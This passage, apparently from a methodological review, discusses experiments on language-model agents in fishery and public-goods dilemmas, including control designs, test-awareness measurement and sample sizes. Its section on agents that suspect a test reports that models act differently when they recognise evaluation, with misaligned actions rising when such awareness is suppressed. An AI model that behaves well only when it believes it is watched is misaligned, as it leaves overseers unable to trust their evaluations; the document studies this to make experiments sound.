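The number also depends on how quickly the resource recovers. In the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, restrained players leave half of their share of the stock and greedy ones leave nothing. If a fraction $f$ of the players are restrained and nobody reacts to anyone else, $f/2$ of the stock remains. When the stock is low, what remains can almost triple before the next round, so a depleted stock recovers only if $3f/2 > 1$, meaning that more than two thirds of the players are restrained. In the lake, the remaining fish can at most double, so the condition becomes $f > 1$. A single fisher who always takes a full fifth of the stock is enough to deplete the lake, unless the others take less or persuade it to stop.

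### Selection in larger populations

So far, the mixture of agents has been fixed, but people can change their agent's instructions after seeing a neighbour's agent earn more. Willis and colleagues simulated this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote hundreds of strategies for 20-round games, half under a collective instruction (using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial") and half under a selfish one. The model then turned each strategy into a program, so the games needed no further model calls and could include up to 256 players.

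The simulated population had 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. In every generation, their agents played in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared earnings with one other user and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. The pressure to copy is fairly weak, because even the largest possible gap in earnings makes copying only 73% likely. The table gives the averages after 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total to the best.

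| Game | Group size | Users with a collective instruction | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common-pool resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |

Small groups do better partly because some of them happen to contain only collective agents. These groups earn so much that other users copy them, even though a collective agent usually earns less than a selfish one in the same group. With 64 players, such groups almost never form.

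A greedy player is also harder to notice in a large group. One greedy player out of four lowers the common-pool stock from full to 84% by the next round, while one out of 64 lowers it only to 99% but still doubles its own catch. The players see how many others cooperated but not which ones, so they cannot retaliate against one defector without hurting everyone.

Even without selfish users, welfare reached only about 50% in common-pool groups of 64 where Gemini generated every strategy under a collective instruction. Willis and colleagues found that the results depended on how strongly users favoured higher earnings, although larger groups carried more risk throughout. The study leaves out conversation, and its strategies cannot change after the game starts.

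The same pressure would apply to a prompt about the future. If $E$ is high, the first users to adopt the prompt earn less than their neighbours and have a reason to drop it before enough others adopt it.

### Changing the rules instead

Tewolde and colleagues changed the game but still told each agent to maximise its own points. They tested six models in every combination on four social dilemmas. The table shows average welfare, where 0% is universal defection and 100% is universal cooperation. The last column shows welfare after a simulated population has shifted toward the highest-earning models.

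| Rules | All combinations of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| New partners each round, with their recent records | 32% | Not measured |
| The same, with the records of their past partners too | 23% | Not measured |
| A mediator that can play for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 80% | 100% |

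Selection favours cooperation under these rules, but it destroyed cooperation in Willis and colleagues' large groups. Players meet repeatedly in both studies, but the results are compatible because retaliation falls mainly on the defector when a player has only one or two partners. A mediator or a contract can also make cooperation the most profitable choice for a purely self-interested agent.

Changing partners removes much of the benefit of repetition. In the first round with new partners, models other than Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of cases in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. An agent with a long-term prompt could have the same difficulty, since new partners cannot see its prompt and may not respond to its record of cooperation by cooperating.

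Better rules, such as contracts, do not always prevent exploitation. When agents could use contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the payoff from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues attribute this to Claude sometimes being too nice.

Agents also have to adopt and enforce the rules. Rehm let agents in his fishery write laws as short programs and vote on them. A law could penalise large catches, move fish between agents or expel a member. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents readily drafted laws to expel members but almost never passed them. Enforcement also has to continue. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* simulated ten simple rule-following agents and found that cooperation faded after the researchers switched off punishment.

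An experimenter can add a trait prompt to one agent without anyone else's consent, but that agent then loses out by holding back. A contract or a fine also affects the agents without the prompt, if they accept it or someone can impose it. Tewolde and colleagues did not test games with a stock that carries over between rounds, so their percentages may not apply to the lake.

The two approaches could also reinforce each other. The threat of losing next month's fish deters only fishers who care about next month, so a prompt that made greedy fishers more patient would make conditional cooperation more effective against them. An experiment to test this would give the long-term prompt to the greedy agents and a conditional strategy to their neighbours, which is the reverse of the usual mixed-group experiment.

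## Designing a comparison that isolates the effect

Suppose a long-term trait prompt raises a fishing group's survival rate from 40% to 80%. The prompt also made the instructions longer and described someone willing to make sacrifices, and it may have led the model to draw on textbook cases of overfishing. Any of these could explain the increase. The table pairs each rival explanation with a control that tests it.

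| Rival explanation | Control | Result that favours the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any extra text changes play | A neutral trait of the same length, such as a liking for tidy desks | The neutral trait helps as much |
| The agents become altruistic | An altruistic trait that doesn't mention time, in groups and alone | Both traits help groups but not a sole owner |
| The agents just take less | An instruction to take less, and a lake that refills completely every month | Treated agents leave fish in the refilling lake too |
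| The prompt leaks the answer | The same prompt without the sustainability threshold or any hint of it | The effect disappears |
| Any disturbance of the activations has this effect | Random vectors of the same length at the same layers | Random vectors help as much |
| The agents only predict better | A sole owner who also predicts next month's stock | Predictions and solo catch improve together |
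| The agents react to the end date | A stated, a hidden and a random last month | The effect appears in only one version |
| Treated agents persuade the others | Discussion on and off | The effect needs discussion |
| The model recognises the story | The same arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting | The effect appears only in the familiar story |
| The model suspects a test | More natural wording, and a question about tests after the game | Treated agents suspect a test more often, and natural wording shrinks the effect |

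An instruction to take less is a weak control on its own. If five agents would normally take 20 tons each, telling them to halve their catch brings them to 10 tons each and a perfect score. The refilling lake solves this problem because a sole owner gains nothing, now or later, by leaving fish in it. A far-sighted agent should therefore take everything, while a merely restrained one will not. The zero-risk version of the collective-risk game works the same way, because a contribution there cannot help anyone.

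Removing a hint can change behaviour in an unexpected direction. The standard prompt of Huynh and colleagues hinted twice at an equal split of 20 units per player. When they deleted the hints, three of the five models still contributed about 20 units. Qwen3-235B's average rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units and Grok 4.20's from 35.1 to 40.0, which is everything a player has. Qwen3-235B's groups now reached the target but earned less, because they overpaid. In the lake, an experimenter should therefore compare catches as well as survival with and without the threshold. (If the prompt contains both a principle and a number, the two-by-two test described earlier separates them.)

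A neutral trait is a fair control for a trait prompt, but not for a prompt that tells the agent how to reason. Yuan and colleagues nearly doubled the total gain in GovSim with a prompt that was about dividing the work and did not mention the future. They compared it with a prompt that had the same inputs, so the two differed only in their reasoning instructions. A prompt that asks an agent to think through future consequences needs a similar control, with as many reasoning steps about something else.

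When random vectors are the control for steering, each run should use a new one, since 30 runs with the same vector test only that vector. A stricter control is a vector computed by the usual method from statements on an unrelated topic, such as tidy desks. It moves the hidden states in a direction that corresponds to something the model represents, which a random vector probably doesn't do.

### The same game in another story

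Models have read a lot about overfishing and the tragedy of the commons, so they may recognise that they should limit their catch without working out why. Changing the story can change how they play. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house where trash builds up and the housemates have to remove it. The table shows average survival in months for the eight models that failed to sustain the fishery and were also tested in the house.

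| Model | Fishery | Trash |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 |

Curvo and colleagues call the two games mathematically equivalent and suggest that the agents worked harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The agents also discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, which they never did in the fishery. But the new story also changes what cooperation requires, from taking less from the lake to doing more work in the house, so a model that is simply eager to help would do well only in the house.

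Moral stories have large effects too. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, both in neutral terms and in stories where defecting meant, for example, violating users' privacy. All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o's average cooperation rose from 20.1% to 68.1%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.7% to 15.3%.

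When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) presented 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas as bare payoffs, without any story, models chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time on average. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends, rather than as business, raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points. That estimate is weaker evidence because it comes from reconstructed results of earlier work, which the paper shrinks by 30% as a precaution.

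*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated game by the same factor, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Cooperation still shifted by up to 64 percentage points, and in opposite directions for different models. A comparison that changes the game's story should therefore keep the payoff numbers the same.

Smaller changes of wording usually have little effect. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of their set-ups for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, cooperation changed by 1.8 percentage points on average. Huynh and colleagues replaced phrases such as "climate account" and removed the name of the game, and four of their five models contributed almost the same as before when the risk was positive. But one of their simple rewordings cut Grok 4.20's contribution from 35.1 units to 20.6. In a Japanese version of the fishery,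 DeepSeek-V3 still survived all twelve months, but its catch was 85.8 tons per agent instead of 119.4. Curvo and colleagues report no significant difference between the languages, which is true of survival but seems doubtful for the catch.

This shows that baselines from different stories are not interchangeable, so every story needs its own untreated group. A prompt about the future may still work in an unfamiliar story, which can be tested by checking whether the gap between treated and untreated groups persists there.

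### Agents that suspect a test

There is no direct evidence on how suspicion of a test affects harvesting, but the effect is worth measuring. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from remarking that it might be in a test. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take misaligned actions. If suspicion makes models behave better, it could also make fishers harvest less.

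The treatment itself may affect whether the model suspects it is being evaluated. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), researchers questioned characters played by a language model. The character written to be wary of exploitation spoke up most about being in an evaluation, and asked whether the researchers were "cataloging my ethical framework". This is only an illustration, because each character answered each question once, in one long conversation that gave it more and more clues. But the paper also cites evidence that models give more socially desirable answers when they recognise a personality test. The long-term trait prompt consists of statements from a published personality questionnaire, so it could have this effect, whereas a prompt about keeping a tidy desk would not.

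Counting the remarks about tests in agents' reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often they suspect one, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Such remarks were extremely rare in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. A better measure is to ask each agent, in a separate call after the game, how likely it thinks it was that the situation was a test. The question is leading, but it leads agents equally in every condition, so the conditions can still be compared.

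### How many runs

The run is the unit of analysis. Huynh and colleagues count each game as one observation because its players share a history, and the same reasoning applies to the lake, where one large catch changes what everybody can do next. Five runs with five fishers and twelve months produce 300 catches, but these carry much less information than 300 independent choices. If the $m$ choices within a run have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, $n$ runs are worth

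$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent choices. With $n=5$, $m=60$ and $\rho=0.5$, that is about 10. A test that treats all 300 catches as independent would often find significant differences where none exist.

When the outcome is survival, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the treatment has no effect. The table shows some results for five runs per condition.

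| Untreated runs that survive | Treated runs that survive | Two-sided $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.21 |

Five runs per condition are therefore enough only when the treatment changes the outcome of nearly every run. If the treatment raises survival from 40% to 80%, the experiment will find a significant difference only about one time in seven. Five runs are also too few for several comparisons. With seven comparisons, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by seven requires $p$ below 0.0071, but $p$ is 0.0079 even when every run survives in one condition and none survives in the other.

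The number of runs per condition needed to detect a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power is roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. For 40% and 80%, this gives 23. Fisher's test is more cautious than the formula assumes and needs about 28.

Catches often cluster at two extremes because some groups deplete the fish stock early and others sustain it. A permutation test suits such data because it assumes no particular distribution. The experimenter shuffles the condition labels among the runs thousands of times, and $p$ is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

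All of this assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. Piatti and colleagues used that setting with five random seeds, and several models had exactly the same survival time and average catch in every run. Arithmetic explains some of these matches, since five fishers who empty a full lake in the first month always average 20 tons. But when Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery with GPT-4-turbo, every agent caught 120 tons in all three runs. Nearly identical runs are weak evidence of what would happen with different wording. Huynh and colleagues also warn that a confidence interval of zero width doesn't show that a model always behaves the same way. Runs are more likely to differ if researchers sample at a normal temperature, shuffle the agents' names and use several paraphrases of each prompt.

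The steering strength must be chosen using separate runs from those that measure its effect. Suppose an experimenter tries ten strengths, none of which has any effect, with five runs each. If the average catch per agent varies between runs with a standard deviation of 25 tons, the best of the ten will look, on average, about 17 tons better than it is by chance alone. New runs at the chosen strength remove this bias. The same bias arises when an experimenter tries ten versions of a prompt and reports the best.

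### An example design

This design tests whether the five long-term statements, or a steering vector built from the questionnaire, lead groups to save a lake by making agents think longer-term. The model has downloadable weights, and the six conditions differ only as shown.

| Condition | Trait text | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Five statements about tidiness | None |
| Long-term | The five long-term statements | None |
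| Altruistic | Five statements about other people's welfare, none about time | None |
| Restrained | Five statements about taking less of everything | None |
| Steered | Same as neutral | Long-term vector |
| Random | Same as neutral | A new random vector in each run |

Every agent has the instruction to earn as much as it can, sees the last three months and reasons in writing before it names a catch. The prompt contains no threshold and no end date, the agents cannot talk, and the program stops after 24 months. Each trait has four paraphrases, with ten runs for each, so there are 40 runs per condition in each of these games:

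1. Group lake. Five fishers share a lake of 120 tons, and the fish left each month grow by half, up to that limit. The sustainable catch is 8 tons each. Agents that remember 10 tons from the published version will empty this lake in the fourth month.
2. Slow solo lake. One fisher owns a lake of 110 tons in which the remaining fish grow by 10%. It can take 10 tons a month forever or 110 once, so it needs a discount factor of at least 10/11. A selfish fisher in the group lake needs the same.
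3. Refilling solo lake. The lake returns to 110 tons every month, whatever the fisher leaves.
4. New story. Five laboratories draw on a shared tank of bacteria, with the same numbers as the group lake. Only the neutral, long-term, steered and random conditions play this one.

If each decision takes one call, this comes to at most 59,520 calls to the model.

The experimenter first runs a pilot to set the regrowth rates and the steering strength. They adjust the regrowth rates until 20% to 60% of group runs with the neutral trait survive and the slow solo lake also leaves room for improvement. They then choose the steering strength with the highest average group catch among those that produce at least 95% valid replies. The results exclude all pilot runs.

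The main measures are the share of group runs that reach month 24 and the total catch. Agents also predict next month's stock and answer the question about tests, in separate calls that don't affect the game. The explanations predict different patterns of catches.

| What the treatment adds | Group lake | Slow solo lake | Refilling solo lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer view | Higher | Higher | Unchanged |
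| Concern for others | Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mere restraint | Higher or lower | Higher or lower | Lower |

The altruistic and restrained conditions test whether the solo games distinguish these patterns. If agents with the altruistic trait also catch more in the slow solo lake, a higher solo catch does not rule out altruism.

The experimenter publishes the following decision rule before the main runs:

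1. The long-term prompt prolongs cooperation if its groups beat the neutral ones on both survival and total catch, each with $p$ below 0.025. The steered groups have to beat the random ones in the same way. The threshold is half of 0.05 because there are two treatments.
2. The treatment works through a longer view if it also raises the catch in the slow solo lake, with $p$ below 0.025, and leaves the catch in the refilling lake within 10% of the comparison condition. The whole 95% confidence interval must lie within that margin, since a non-significant difference could just mean too few runs.
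3. Step 2 counts only if the restrained trait lowers the catch in the refilling lake and the altruistic trait leaves the catch in the slow solo lake within 10% of the neutral one.
4. If the group result does not recur in the new story, with $p$ below 0.05, the claim covers fishing only.

With 40 runs per condition, the survival test in step 1 has about a 90% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 40% to 80%. If a treatment passes step 2, the stock predictions help separate foresight from patience. A vector that passes should also go through the money, generosity and risk tests described earlier.

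### The checklist applied to a published experiment

The table applies these controls to *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, the 2025 paper by Nguyen and colleagues.

| Control | Present? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | Partly | A short-term trait in the same format, but no neutral one |
| Altruistic trait | No | |
| Plain restraint | Partly | Agents that act at random, but no instruction to take less |
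| No leaked answer | Mostly | The trait contains no threshold, but the wording of the basic rationale is unpublished |
| Random vectors | No | Negative strengths and a vector from one pair of sentences |
| Sole owner | No | |
| End date varied | No | The paper doesn't say whether agents knew the number of steps |
| Discussion on and off | No | The apple game has none and the GovSim stories have it, but no game has both versions |
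| Unfamiliar story | Partly | Four settings, all of them well-known kinds of commons |
| Test awareness | No | |
| Enough runs | Mostly | 20 per condition, but 10 per steering strength |
| Separate runs for choosing the strength | Not reported | |
| Decision rule fixed in advance | Not reported | |

The paper does best on sample size, with twenty runs per condition, four times as many as Piatti and colleagues used in each story. Nguyen and colleagues report no correction for multiple comparisons, but most of the marked differences are clear enough to survive one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the main results.

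The random agents are a useful control. They choose among four actions with equal probability, so two of them should collect about 25 apples in 50 steps, earn about 125, and almost never exhaust both regions. Two greedy agents earn slightly less. A treated group that earns much more than 125 is therefore doing better than this crude restraint. But the coin-flipping agents described earlier would earn about 200, so a fair control has to match the treated agents' picking rate.

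Negative steering strengths made the agents greedier. A general disturbance of the model would not readily explain this, since it should have similar effects in both directions. Testing random vectors would still show how much of the improvement at positive strengths comes from the vector's meaning.

The extended abstract of *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* shows a prompt that could raise test awareness, because it tells the agents they are in "a two-player game". The treated agents' diagrams all contain this line, so it probably does not explain the differences between those agents. But it may have made them all act more like players in a game-theory exercise than like people who share an orchard.

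The most important missing controls are the altruistic trait and the sole-owner condition, because without them generosity could explain the results as well as a longer view does. Adding a neutral trait, an altruistic trait and random vectors to the two-agent apple game would take 60 more runs per model at the original sample size, or at most 6,000 decisions. A sole-owner version of the baseline and long-term conditions would take another 40 runs, or at most 2,000 decisions.
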